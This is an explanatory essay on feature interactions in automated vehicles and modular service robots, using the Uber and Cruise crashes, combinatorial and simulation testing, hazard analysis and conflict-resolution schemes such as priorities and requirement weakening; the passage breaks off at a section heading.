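On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had configured it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, gives two reasons for that decision. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between the systems if both sent braking commands.

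Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path again without them. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

By then, the car would have had to brake harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² to avoid the woman. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to let the human operator take over. The operator had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

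The pause may have made little difference, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car could have lost at most ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph, in the 1.2 seconds available.

There is a good case for calling this a feature interaction. Two systems could each brake for obstacles, but they interfered through a shared radio band and could have sent conflicting commands to the same brakes. Uber resolved the conflict by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, which probably mattered a great deal. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or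 slowed down significantly.

The argument against calling the crash a feature interaction is that only one of the two systems was running that night. Uber's software failed by itself, because it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and lost track of the woman each time it reclassified her. A car built without Volvo's emergency braking would have crashed in the same way, so the crash fails the test of minimality.

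The case against seems right about the crash itself, but the interaction explains why the car had no working backup. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of safety redundancy, and it also criticised how Uber supervised its operators. Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. It changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's emergency braking takes priority.

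### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned from a law firm, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent traced the second movement through several parts of the software.

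1. To work out where the impact had occurred, the collision detection software used the tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so her tracked position was wrong.
2. The software therefore classified a frontal impact as a side impact. For a side impact, the taxi's rules called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
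3. The taxi was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.
4. The pedestrian's body was stopping one wheel from turning normally. A separate function that monitors the car for malfunctions detected the difference between the wheels and brought the taxi to a halt.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which supports calling this a feature interaction. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape, and the dragging required both the wrong classification and the pull-over rule. As in the door failure, a recovery behaviour moved a vehicle that should have stayed still. The last interaction was helpful, since a function meant for equipment problems ended the dragging. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi might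 otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

The argument against counting this as a feature interaction is that the collision detection software had already failed at its only task, identifying the impact correctly, before the pull-over rule took effect. The narrow definition excludes cases where a component fails at its own task, which is why it also excluded the steering-angle error in the Toyota Sequoia. Cruise's recall concerned the same software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, names the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and covers the driving systems of 950 vehicles. In a separate document, NHTSA quotes Cruise's explanation that this subsystem could make a car try to pull over when it should have remained stationary.

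Exponent found no software faults, but that does not make the first argument sound. Koopman distinguishes implementation defects from functional insufficiencies, in which software runs as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. Software that cannot locate a person directly in front of the car is insufficient in this sense, even if its code has no faults. Under the narrow definition of feature interaction, then, the dragging was mainly an error that spread from one module to another. The broad definition would count it as a feature interaction, because the collision software changed what the planning software did.

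Koopman is more interested in the decision to move at all. The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but he points out that the term means only a stable stop, which may not minimize risk. The taxi had recent data suggesting that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. He thinks it should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

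## How interactions are counted and found

The door failure occurs only when three modules are combined, so testing the modules in pairs would miss it. Testing larger combinations is harder because their number roughly doubles with each added feature.

### Pairs and larger combinations

A robot with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. The second number is all 2ⁿ subsets minus the n single features and the empty set. Apel and colleagues use both formulas to explain why some researchers look only at pairs.

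| Features | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 11 | 55 | 165 | 2,036 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

An eleventh feature adds 1,023 combinations, one for each way of joining it to one or more of the other ten. Only 10 of these are pairs. The robot had 1,013 combinations before, and a new feature always creates more combinations than the robot already had. The example robot's first three modules have four combinations between them, and the door-opening skill adds seven.

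A robot whose modules never change takes less work to test than these numbers suggest. Its maker can install all the modules and test the complete robot, which contains every combination. The hard part is then creating the situation that triggers a failure. The door failure occurs only if somebody blocks the doorway for 10 seconds while the arm is holding the door, so the robot would pass a shorter test.

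A skill store with twenty optional skills allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different selections, so there is no single complete robot to test. Testing a robot with all twenty installed would miss failures that occur only when a particular feature is absent, such as a conflict between a car's pedals that a brake override would have resolved.

### The argument for testing small combinations

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs that each have 10 possible values. It has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, while most budgets allow a few hundred tests. They argue that testing a small fraction of the combinations may be enough. Their argument has six premises.

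1. Every failure has a trigger made up of a few factors, such as two settings that must both have particular values.
2. Testers know the largest number of factors that any trigger needs. Call it t.
3. Each factor has only a few possible values, or testers can divide its range into classes within which the software behaves alike.
4. The order and timing of events make no difference.
5. Testers can recognise a failure when it happens.
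6. An affordable set of tests can include every combination of t values.

If all six are true, passing those tests is as good as passing every possible test.

Fewer tests are needed because each one covers many combinations. With ten on/off settings, each test contains 120 triples of settings. Each triple has eight possible patterns of on and off, so there are 960 patterns to cover, which takes at least eight tests. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows a set of 13 tests, called a covering array, that covers all 960, whereas exhaustive testing would take 1,024 tests.

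For the device with 20 inputs, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four values. Software that runs in milliseconds can complete these quickly. A real robot that needed five minutes for each test would take 69 days of continuous testing, so robot makers would have to run most of the tests in simulation.

### How many factors real failures need

The claim that only a few conditions are needed to trigger a failure rests on bug reports. In 1999, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, began counting the conditions behind real failures. In the 109 medical device recall reports that had enough detail, testing all pairs of settings could have exposed 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures,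 and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data. Across all the software they reviewed, the most complex triggers involved four to six conditions.

NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* reports the same ceiling for six data sets but calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Kuhn co-wrote four of the five papers behind those data sets, and one set consisted of errors that researchers had planted. The evidence has since grown to thousands of failure reports, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*, and all or nearly all of the failures involved no more than six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, recommends testing combinations of four to six values but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

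Most of this software has little in common with a robot's. The closest example is the Remote Agent, which planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. According to Kuhn and colleagues, testing all pairs of input values detected over 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner found a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The researchers who tested it did not determine how many factors had to combine to trigger the other bugs.

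Apel and colleagues looked for interactions among features in four large programs, including the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. Inside the Linux code, they found interactions among more than 30 features. Interactions with effects a user could notice, such as a wrong result or a loss of speed, seldom involved many features. But all four programs had some interactions among three or more features, which Apel and colleagues took as a warning against checking only pairs.

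### Whether these results apply to robots

In the NIST studies, a factor is usually a setting or an input value. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a failure that required an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres a minute. Both could belong to one module, so a limit of six factors is not a limit of six modules.

Whether the door failure falls within the limit depends on what the tester counts as a factor. A tester might count four factors: a door with a spring, a robot holding it open, a person in the way and a wait of 10 seconds. That is well within the limit. In a skill store, the modules are optional, so the three modules count too, and the total of seven is over the limit.

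The order of events also matters. If the guest steps into the doorway before the robot grips the door, the robot halts and later reverses without harming anyone. Kuhn and colleagues expected combinatorial testing to be less effective for real-time software that depends on sequences of events.

Dividing values into classes is risky too. The braking conflict begins at about 0.7 m/s, but that boundary comes from combining the limits of two modules. A team that tests only one of them has no reason to start a new class at that speed.

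The NIST results are therefore a good reason to test triples of modules as well as pairs. The example robot has only four triples, and one of them contains the door failure. But the results do not justify calling a robot fully tested once it passes these tests, because the premises about timing and classes of values do not hold for robots.

### Dependencies that engineers do not know about

Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017) give a reason to distrust shortlists of suspected feature combinations, though testing only those could save effort. Their study, *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, first published in 2013, covered 94 features of a future BMW, all concerned with driving dynamics or driver assistance. A program traced which features sent data to which others and found 1,451 dependencies, about one in six of those possible. Only nine features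 had no dependencies, and one feature influenced 53 others.

Four BMW experts then reviewed 100 of the dependencies, 58 of which they had not known about. After examining the signals involved, they found a reasonable explanation for 48 of those 58. Poor documentation was one reason the experts had been unaware of dependencies. One expert explained that nobody wrote down dependencies between features that were known to work together.

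A dependency in this study means only that data flows from one feature to another, so many of the 1,451 are probably intended and harmless. But the count left out links that exist only through the car's surroundings, which software records are least likely to contain. The experts worked for the company building the car, and someone who writes a skill for a robot store would probably know even less about the other modules.

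### Model checking

A model checker explores every state that a program, or a model of it, can reach. If one of those states violates a requirement, the checker reports the steps that led there.

*Feature-Aware Verification* (Apel, Speidel and colleagues, 2011) used this method on an email system based on Hall's work. In one interaction, between encryption and forwarding, Ann sends Bob an encrypted message, and Bob's account forwards all his mail to Carl. If Bob's account does not have Carl's encryption key, it forwards the message as plain text. The encryption feature's requirement was that a message that arrives encrypted must never leave unencrypted. The checker found the interaction even though this requirement did not mention forwarding. This is encouraging for modular robots, since the developer of one module can write a useful requirement without knowing which others exist.

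Apel and colleagues also avoided checking each combination separately. They built one program containing all the features, with an on/off variable for each, and let the checker consider both values of every variable, so a single run covered all the combinations. The checker found every interaction in Hall's system. The single run saved the most time when there were few or no interactions to find.

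The method needs requirements precise enough for a computer to check, and it misses any failure that those requirements permit. In the door failure, each module does what it was designed to do, so a checker with only the modules' own requirements would report no error. To catch the failure, the checker would also need a requirement that the robot never let a door close on a person, and a model of how the door moves.

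Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* that simulations of cars and pedestrians rely on continuous calculations that model checkers generally cannot handle. They add that most earlier studies of this kind checked only pairs of features and modelled them without the sensors or the surroundings.

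### Ruling combinations out

*Morse*, by Millet, Day and Joyce, presents a tool of the same name that looks for features that cannot interact, so that engineers can concentrate on the rest. Engineers describe what each feature can influence and under what conditions. The tool then searches for anything that two or more features could influence at the same time. For example, a car's reversing assistant brakes only in reverse gear, and its collision avoidance brakes only in drive. The two can never brake at the same time, so engineers don't need to test them as a pair.

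Juarez-Dominguez had earlier run a model checker 22 times on pairs of seven car features and found four pairs that interacted. Morse used 17 short statements about the same features to reduce the 22 checks to six. Those six included all four known interactions, and one of them tested a group of three features, which the pairwise checks could not have covered.

Morse can also handle physical quantities, which makes it promising for robots. An engineer might describe the example robot as follows.

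- The protective stop influences the wheels when a person is ahead.
- The route planner influences the wheels after 10 seconds without progress.
- The door-opening skill influences the door when the arm is holding it.
- The wheels influence the door when the arm is holding it.

From these statements, Morse would put all three modules in one group, because all three can affect the door at the same time. That group would give an engineer good reason to test the doorway. But if the engineer forgot the last statement, Morse would find only one module that affects the door. The group would shrink to the protective stop and the planner, and the tool would wrongly rule out the dangerous combination.

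Morse relies on its users to list every influence. The BMW experts did not know about 58 out of 100 dependencies, which suggests that a complete list is hard to produce. The tool also identifies only possible interactions, so engineers still need another method to check each group.

Millet and colleagues also applied Morse to the 1993 crash of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw, where the aircraft's computer was slow to register the landing, which delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust. Given 20 statements, the tool identified a group containing rain, wind, brakes, spoilers and reverse thrust. This shows that it can handle weather as well as software, but Millet and colleagues wrote the statements from the accident report, and it is much harder to think of the right ones before a crash.

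### Static analysis of source code

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. In 2019, Muscedere and colleagues applied it to Autonomoose, the University of Waterloo's self-driving software, which has 14 ROS features and about 74,000 lines of code. Their tool extracted facts from the code, such as which feature publishes to which topic and which variables determine what a feature does next. It then searched these facts for five patterns that can indicate an interaction.

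| Pattern | What the tool searches for | Warnings | Judged probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication loop | A feature's message leads to a message back to the same feature | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple publishers | Several features send messages to one receiver, and one may drown out the others | 0 | 0 |
| Race condition | Messages from different features change the same variable | 11 | 2 |
| Behaviour alteration | A message changes a variable that controls what the receiving feature does | 1,368 | 122 |
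| Publish alteration | A message changes what the receiving feature sends to others | 64 | 25 |

One of the researchers judged 150 of the 1,444 warnings, or about 10%, to be "probable" interactions, meaning that they were worth a closer look. Many of the 150 were intended. An Autonomoose developer looked at ten of the behaviour-alteration warnings and found none interesting, since features are supposed to respond to messages.

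The developers were more interested in publish alterations with a long chain of steps between cause and effect, which a programmer could easily overlook. They rated six out of ten as probable, including four that the researchers had rated unlikely. Muscedere and colleagues therefore suggest that sorting warnings by the length of the chain might make the method more useful.

Static analysis needs no written requirements and can cover a whole program, including situations that no tester has thought of. However, it is weak at handling effects that pass through the physical world. Muscedere and colleagues rated 27 publish alterations as unlikely because the messages that started them came from sensors and not from another feature. But on a robot, one module's action often affects another through a sensor. When the planner reverses the example robot, the door-opening skill may detect the movement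 only through a wheel sensor. An analyst who followed the same rule would dismiss the warning about the interaction that leads to the door failure.

### Simulation guided by search

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested four driving functions from IEE, an industrial partner: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. An integration component received all their commands and selected which to send to the brakes, throttle and steering. IEE's engineers had written two versions of it, with different rules for resolving the conflicts they knew about.

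Each test was a short traffic scene, defined by the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign, and the amount of fog. A search program ran a varied set of scenes in a simulator and scored how close each came to a failure. It then combined and altered the most promising scenes and ran the new ones, repeating this for 12 hours.

A scene's score improved in three stages. First, the scene had to trigger a particular rule in the integration component. Then the component had to override a function with a less safe command, such as weaker braking than the function had requested. Finally, the car had to come closer to breaking a safety requirement, such as not hitting a pedestrian. A failure counted as an interaction only if it disappeared when the function responsible for that requirement ran alone.

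Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the search 20 times with each of three kinds of score to find out which stages mattered. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found in 12 hours.

| What the score rewarded | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Using every rule | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Using every rule and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these, plus unsafe overrides | 5.9 | 7.2 |

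The simplest of the three searches missed most of the failures, even though all three used every rule in the integration component and so scored equally on a common measure of thoroughness. A robot maker's report that its tests covered all the code is therefore weak evidence that they found the interactions. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed four of the failures to IEE's engineers, who confirmed that these were real interactions they had not known about. The team later worked on repairing such failures automatically (Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020, *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*).

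This is the strongest evidence that any of these methods can find unknown interactions between functions that share a vehicle. The search needed access to the integration component's code but treated the four functions as black boxes, so it also suits learned skills, whose behaviour depends on millions of trained parameters that nobody can read as rules.

The method would need changes before it could find the door failure. It assigns each safety requirement to one function, but no function on the example robot is responsible for keeping doors from closing on people. It also requires someone to specify in advance which commands are safer. Braking harder is usually safer for a car, but in the door failure, reversing away from a person looks safe and causes the harm. The simulator would also need doors with springs and guests who try to squeeze past. Even with these changes, a search that finds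 no failures would not prove that none exist.

More recent work applies search to several vehicles at once. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that avoids a car following a fixed script. When a second self-driving car replaces the scripted one and keeps its start and destination, the two collide because each reacts to the other. The paper's program, EVITA, records an interaction whenever a vehicle changes its planned path and the likely cause is another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign. EVITA searches for scenes with many different interactions and few vehicles, and it triggered a wider variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier tool.

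EVITA tests separate vehicles, so its results are only indirect evidence about modules inside one robot. But the scripted car is much like a simple stand-in for a robot's route planner. A developer who tests a new skill against the stand-in will not see how the real planner reacts to the skill.

### Hazard analysis with several controllers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works backwards from the harm. Analysts list the hazards, then draw a diagram of everything that gives commands, including people, and the feedback each receives. They then ask four questions about every command.

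1. Could it be dangerous if the controller does not give the command?
2. Could it be dangerous if the controller does give it?
3. Could it be dangerous too early, too late or in the wrong order?
4. Could it be dangerous if it stops too soon or lasts too long?

For each dangerous case, the analysts look for possible causes, such as missing feedback or a conflict with another controller.

On the example robot, one command is the planner's order to reverse. By asking when reversing could be dangerous, the analysts find the case where the arm is holding a door and somebody is in the doorway. The diagram would also show that the planner receives no feedback about what the arm is holding, which explains why it would reverse anyway. The analysts can get this far without code or a simulator, and the failure can happen even when every module meets its own requirements.

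The analysts do need somebody who knows that hotel doors have springs and thinks to mention it. STPA organises the search for dangerous cases, but it cannot show whether the analysts have found them all. It also takes time, and a new skill can reopen questions they had already answered. Before the hotel installed the door-opening skill, reversing away from a guest was sensible. Afterwards, the analysts would have to reconsider every command that moves the wheels, including those from unchanged modules.

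## How conflicts between modules are resolved

Once engineers know that the example robot's protective stop and tray-carrying skill conflict over braking, they still have to decide how hard the robot should brake. Researchers call the rule or mechanism that determines this a resolution, and the component that applies it a resolver.

### Exceptions for every known conflict

Developers can resolve a conflict by adding an exception to a module's rule. For example, they could change the tray-carrying skill's rule to "brake at no more than 0.5 m/s² unless the protective stop is active". One exception is easy to add, but a module may need a different one for each combination of other modules. On a robot with n modules, each module could need up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 exceptions, which is 511 for a robot with ten modules.

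Most feature combinations need no exception, but engineers have to examine each one to find out. Atlee credits Zave with the phrase "death by exceptions" and mentions that telephone systems can have more than 1,000 features. Moving the exceptions into separate modules, one for each combination, makes the code tidier but doesn't reduce the number of exceptions.

Writing exceptions is hardest for outside developers. To prevent the door failure with an exception, the company that wrote the door-opening skill would have to know that the route planner reverses after 10 seconds and that the protective stop can cause the wait. It cannot edit either module, and it does not know which other skills a hotel will install. The robot's maker could write the exceptions instead, but it would have to study every skill in the store, and do so again whenever a new one appeared. Carmakers have a similar problem.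 In *Property-Driven Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions*, Raghavan, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) considered requiring every car feature to come with a model that predicts its behaviour, but rejected the idea as unrealistic, partly because outside suppliers write and update many of the features.

Atlee suggests that engineers resolve conflicts by hand within a family of related features, such as the variants of cruise control, and rely on default rules for conflicts between unrelated features. A skill store needs default rules because they do not depend on which features are present.

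### Fixed priorities

The simplest default for resolving a conflict is to rank the modules and follow the highest-ranked one. Rodney Brooks's 1986 layered control system built a ranking into a mobile robot. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third made it explore. All the layers ran at once, and a higher layer could block a lower layer's signals or replace them with its own.

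Brooks's order, in which the newest layer goes on top and can override those below, suits a laboratory where one team writes every layer and knows what the lower ones do. It would be risky on a robot with a skill store because the newest skill could override collision avoidance, so a certifier would want the protective stop at the top.

*Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things* (Zave, Cheung and Yarosh, 2015) works out a priority scheme in detail for an electronic door lock. It ranks the lock's four features as follows, highest first.

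1. Electronic operation locks or unlocks the door when somebody asks at the keypad.
2. Intruder defence locks the door when sensors detect someone behind the house.
3. Hands-free entry unlocks the door when a resident's car arrives.
4. Night lock keeps the door locked at night.

A coordinator keeps a list of each feature's current request and sends the highest-ranked request to the lock. Features withdraw requests that no longer apply, so that lower-ranked ones can take effect. For example, if a resident unlocks the door at night, that request expires after a minute and the night lock takes over again.

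People found this fairly easy to follow. Twenty participants read a 350-word manual and then predicted the state of the lock in 20 scenarios. They were right 88% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

A ranking has two drawbacks for robots. The losing feature has no effect, even when it also prevents harm. Zave and colleagues also limit their method to devices that can accept a new setting at any moment, such as a lock or a dimmer switch, which rules out a robot arm that is halfway through opening a heavy door.

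### Features in a chain

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave's Distributed Feature Composition (1998) connects telephone features in a line. Each feature receives a signal from its neighbour, acts on it, and controls what passes to the next. Two features never react to the same event at once, and none needs information about the others in the line. Their order determines their priority, as it did for call waiting and call forwarding.

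On the example robot, a speed command could pass through the tray-carrying skill and then the protective stop. The protective stop would set the final command, and the robot would stop in time. In the opposite order, the tray-carrying skill would reduce the protective stop's braking to 0.5 m/s², and the robot would travel 1.0 m. Atlee criticizes chaining because it resolves conflicts implicitly. The tray's priority over the guest isn't written anywhere in the code, so a reviewer has to work it out from the order.

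Choosing the order is also hard. Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, note that developers may have to consider up to n! orders for n features, which is 24 for four features and about 3.6 million for ten. An eleventh feature can go in only 11 places in a settled order of ten, but all of them may be wrong if it should win one conflict with another feature and lose a second conflict with that same feature.

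Chains can also create new interactions. Zave's *About Feature Interaction* describes telephone features that use the audio channel for tones and menus. These features can interfere with one another when several share a line.

### A rule for each variable

Bocovich and Atlee attach the rule for resolving conflicts to the variable being controlled, such as a car's steering angle. Every feature sends its commands for that variable to the variable's resolver, which combines them without checking which features they came from. In a study of 24 car features, they found only eight controlled variables. More than one feature could change six of them, so they wrote a resolver for each of those six.

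| Variable | Rule when commands conflict |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Driver first, then safety features, then others; the lowest value within a group |
| Steering | Driver first, then the average of the features' commands |
| Brake pressure | Safety features first, then driver, then others; usually the highest value, but the average of the safety commands if the car is swaying |
| Warning light | Every requested setting in turn, strongest first |
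| Warning chime | The most urgent sound |
| Air flow | Air quality before temperature; the highest value within a group |

Six rules replace a very large number of possible exceptions, and a new feature usually needs only a label such as "safety" or "non-safety". A skill store would have to check those labels itself. Otherwise, a developer could label every command "safety" so that it outranks the route planner's commands.

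The 2014 resolvers handled each moment separately, which could make a car shudder as features alternately sped it up and slowed it down. In *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017) reduced this by letting features send limits as well as targets. They simulated a car with cruise control set to 100 km/h on a road with a 90 km/h limit. When the speed limiter could send only target speeds, the car repeatedly broke the limit and slowed down again. When the limiter sent an upper bound, the speed was much steadier.

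Zibaeenejad and colleagues also began to address tasks that take time, such as changing lanes. A task needs permission from the resolvers to begin and then has priority until it finishes, unless the driver or an emergency feature interrupts it. An interrupted task does not try to recover, so the driver and the other features have to deal with the situation, but a hotel robot that stops with a door half open has no driver to take over.

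### Choosing by predicted outcome

A fixed rule can be wrong in an unusual situation. Raghavan and colleagues simulated a car travelling between two others in a single lane. Its cruise control sent a command to speed up, and its speed limiter sent a command to slow down. A resolver that always chose the lower acceleration, on the assumption that slower is safer, caused the car behind to hit the middle one after about 45 seconds.

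Their alternative starts from a property that the whole vehicle should have, in this case that the time to collision with either neighbour stays above a minimum. The resolver then repeats four steps every tenth of a second.

1. It collects the conflicting commands.
2. For each command, it predicts the next few seconds, on the assumption that the command stays the same.
3. It calculates the margin by which each prediction satisfies or violates the property.
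4. It sends the command with the best margin.

In a worked example, the car is 12 m behind another and closing at 10 km/h, so they would collide in about 4.3 seconds. The property requires the time to collision to rise above 5 seconds within the prediction period. The best predicted time is 3.19 seconds with the cruise control's command and 4.59 seconds with the speed limiter's. Neither meets the requirement, and the resolver chooses the speed limiter because it comes closer.

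In the simulation that had ended in a rear collision, this resolver let the car accelerate away, then alternated between the two features until all three cars settled at similar speeds. In another simulation, where partial braking conflicted with cruise control, it delayed the first collision by about three seconds but did not prevent it. The resolver added 15% to 18% to the simulation's running time.

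Sometimes every proposed command is bad. *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues, 2020) describes a resolver that can create a new command between the proposed ones. Engineers give each requirement a weight, and the resolver maximises the weighted sum of the margins by which the requirements are met. Gafford and colleagues report that in 1,500 drone simulations, this method satisfied the combined requirements better than either priorities or a choice among the proposed commands.

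However, the total can be good even when one requirement is badly missed. In the paper's own worked example, one drone chases another into the corner of its permitted area. One feature would fly the chased drone back towards its pursuer, and the other would fly it out of bounds. The resolver sends it sideways along the edge. After a second it is well clear of the boundary but only about 1.4 m from its pursuer, instead of the required 4 m.

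### Weakening the requirements

Chu and colleagues (2023) accept that features sometimes cannot all meet their requirements, and look for the smallest change to the requirements that removes the conflict. To make the requirements precise enough for a computer to adjust, they write them in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. The notation combines a comparison, such as "altitude above 5 m", with a time window and a word such as "always" or "eventually". For example, □[0,2](altitude > 5) means that the altitude must stay above 5 m for the next two seconds.

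A formula in this logic has a margin, which researchers call its robustness. If a formula requires a drone to stay above 5 m, and the drone's altitude is 6 m, then 3 m, then 5.5 m, the margin is −2 because the drone is 2 m too low at its lowest point. Lowering the threshold to 2 m would raise the margin to +1, as would keeping the 5 m threshold but applying it only at the start. The degree of weakening is the gain in margin, which is 3 in both cases.

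When two requirements conflict, the resolver solves an optimisation problem. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the degrees to which it weakens them. It looks for the weakened requirements and the sequence of commands that

minimise Δ₁ + Δ₂

subject to three conditions:

- the predicted states follow from the current state, the commands and a model of the surroundings;
- both weakened requirements hold in those states;
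- neither requirement becomes weaker than a minimum that the engineers set in advance.

If no solution exists, the resolver falls back on the command of one of the features.

Chu and colleagues used two simulated drones to test a resolver that can weaken requirements. The drone carrying a donor organ originally had to begin landing when its battery fell below 40%. The resolver could lower that threshold to 20%, but it could not weaken the requirement to arrive on time. The other drone had to stay more than 10 m from a pursuer and move away from a boundary if it came within 20 m of it. The resolver could reduce both distances to 2 m. Each drone flew 25 random scenarios four times, twice with weakening and twice with fixed priorities.

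Weakening achieved a better average margin across the two requirements than priorities did for both drones, but this measure favours compromise, since a priority rule deliberately gives up one requirement. Chu and colleagues had also expected weakening to protect the minimum requirements more reliably, but that hypothesis failed. In the worst case, the second drone's margin on its boundary requirement was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with priorities. Although weakening did better, a minimum that the resolver cannot guarantee is of little use to a certifier. The failure occurred because the drone sometimes reached a position from which it could no longer avoid the boundary, so the optimisation had no solution.

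### The braking conflict under each rule

The table compares three simple rules at 1.0 m/s, given the limits of 0.5 m for stopping and 0.5 m/s² for braking.

| Rule | Braking | Stopping distance | Speed after 0.5 m | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 1.0 m/s² | 0.5 m | 0 | Tray carrying; the liquid spills |
| Gentlest braking wins | 0.5 m/s² | 1.0 m | 0.7 m/s | Protective stop, by 0.5 m |
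| Average | 0.75 m/s² | 0.67 m | 0.5 m/s | Both |

Ranking the protective stop highest, placing it last in a chain, or applying Bocovich and Atlee's rule for brake pressure results in hard braking. With prediction, the result depends on the property being checked. The result is hard braking for "stop within 0.5 m" and gentle braking for "do not spill".

Averaging works badly here because both requirements have thresholds, although it is a reasonable way to combine two small steering corrections. Compared with gentle braking, averaging only lowers the speed at which the robot hits a person.

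Weakening can produce a similar compromise if engineers allow both requirements to weaken by any amount. If the robot brakes at a m/s², it stops in 1/(2a) metres, so a simple version of the optimisation minimises (1/(2a) − 0.5) + (a − 0.5). The minimum is at a = 1/√2, or about 0.71 m/s², where the robot stops in about 0.71 m and breaks both original requirements.

This answer depends on the units, because the sum adds metres to metres per second squared. If the engineers measured the distance in centimetres, each centimetre of overshoot would count as much as a metre did before, and the best solution would be to brake at 1.0 m/s². Gafford and colleagues warn that margins for different requirements cannot simply be added, so they first convert each margin to a common scale. Engineers choose that scale, so they still have to decide how many centimetres of overshoot are as bad as a spilled drink.

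Safety first is the best of the three rules for this conflict, since hitting a guest defeats the purpose of the protective stop. The outcome is still not good, because hot coffee can injure the same guest. A lower speed limit would avoid having to choose between a collision and a spill.

### When to weaken a safety requirement

Chu and colleagues say that their approach may not suit emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable, and that a fixed priority may be better. Their resolver is also slow for this purpose. It took 0.28 seconds on average, which was acceptable for a drone that updated its commands every half second. If the example robot waited that long before braking from 1.0 m/s, it would need to brake at about 2.3 m/s², more than twice as hard as without a delay. A faster computer or a simpler problem would shorten the delay, but the robot should still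 start braking before resolving the conflict.

Weakening a safety requirement is easier to defend in some situations, such as when every available action breaks at least one requirement. For example, when the organ drone must risk either the patient or a crash, refusing to weaken any requirement would not remove either risk.

Another case is when the requirement includes a margin that the situation does not need. If the robot detects a guest 3 m away, stopping in 0.67 m harms nobody. But the engineers should probably rewrite the requirement to depend on the distance to the guest, because letting a resolver relax a badly written rule hides the real limit from whoever assesses the robot.

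A maker could also set a comfortable target and a hard minimum requirement, and have the certifier assess the minimum requirement. For the example robot, the target might be to stop within 0.4 m and the minimum requirement to stop within 0.5 m. The resolver could then weaken the target to as much as 0.5 m without affecting the safety case, because the maker has already shown that stopping within 0.5 m is safe. This is acceptable only if something else enforces the minimum requirement when the optimisation has no solution. A fixed priority for the protective stop could do that.

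### Interactions with the resolver

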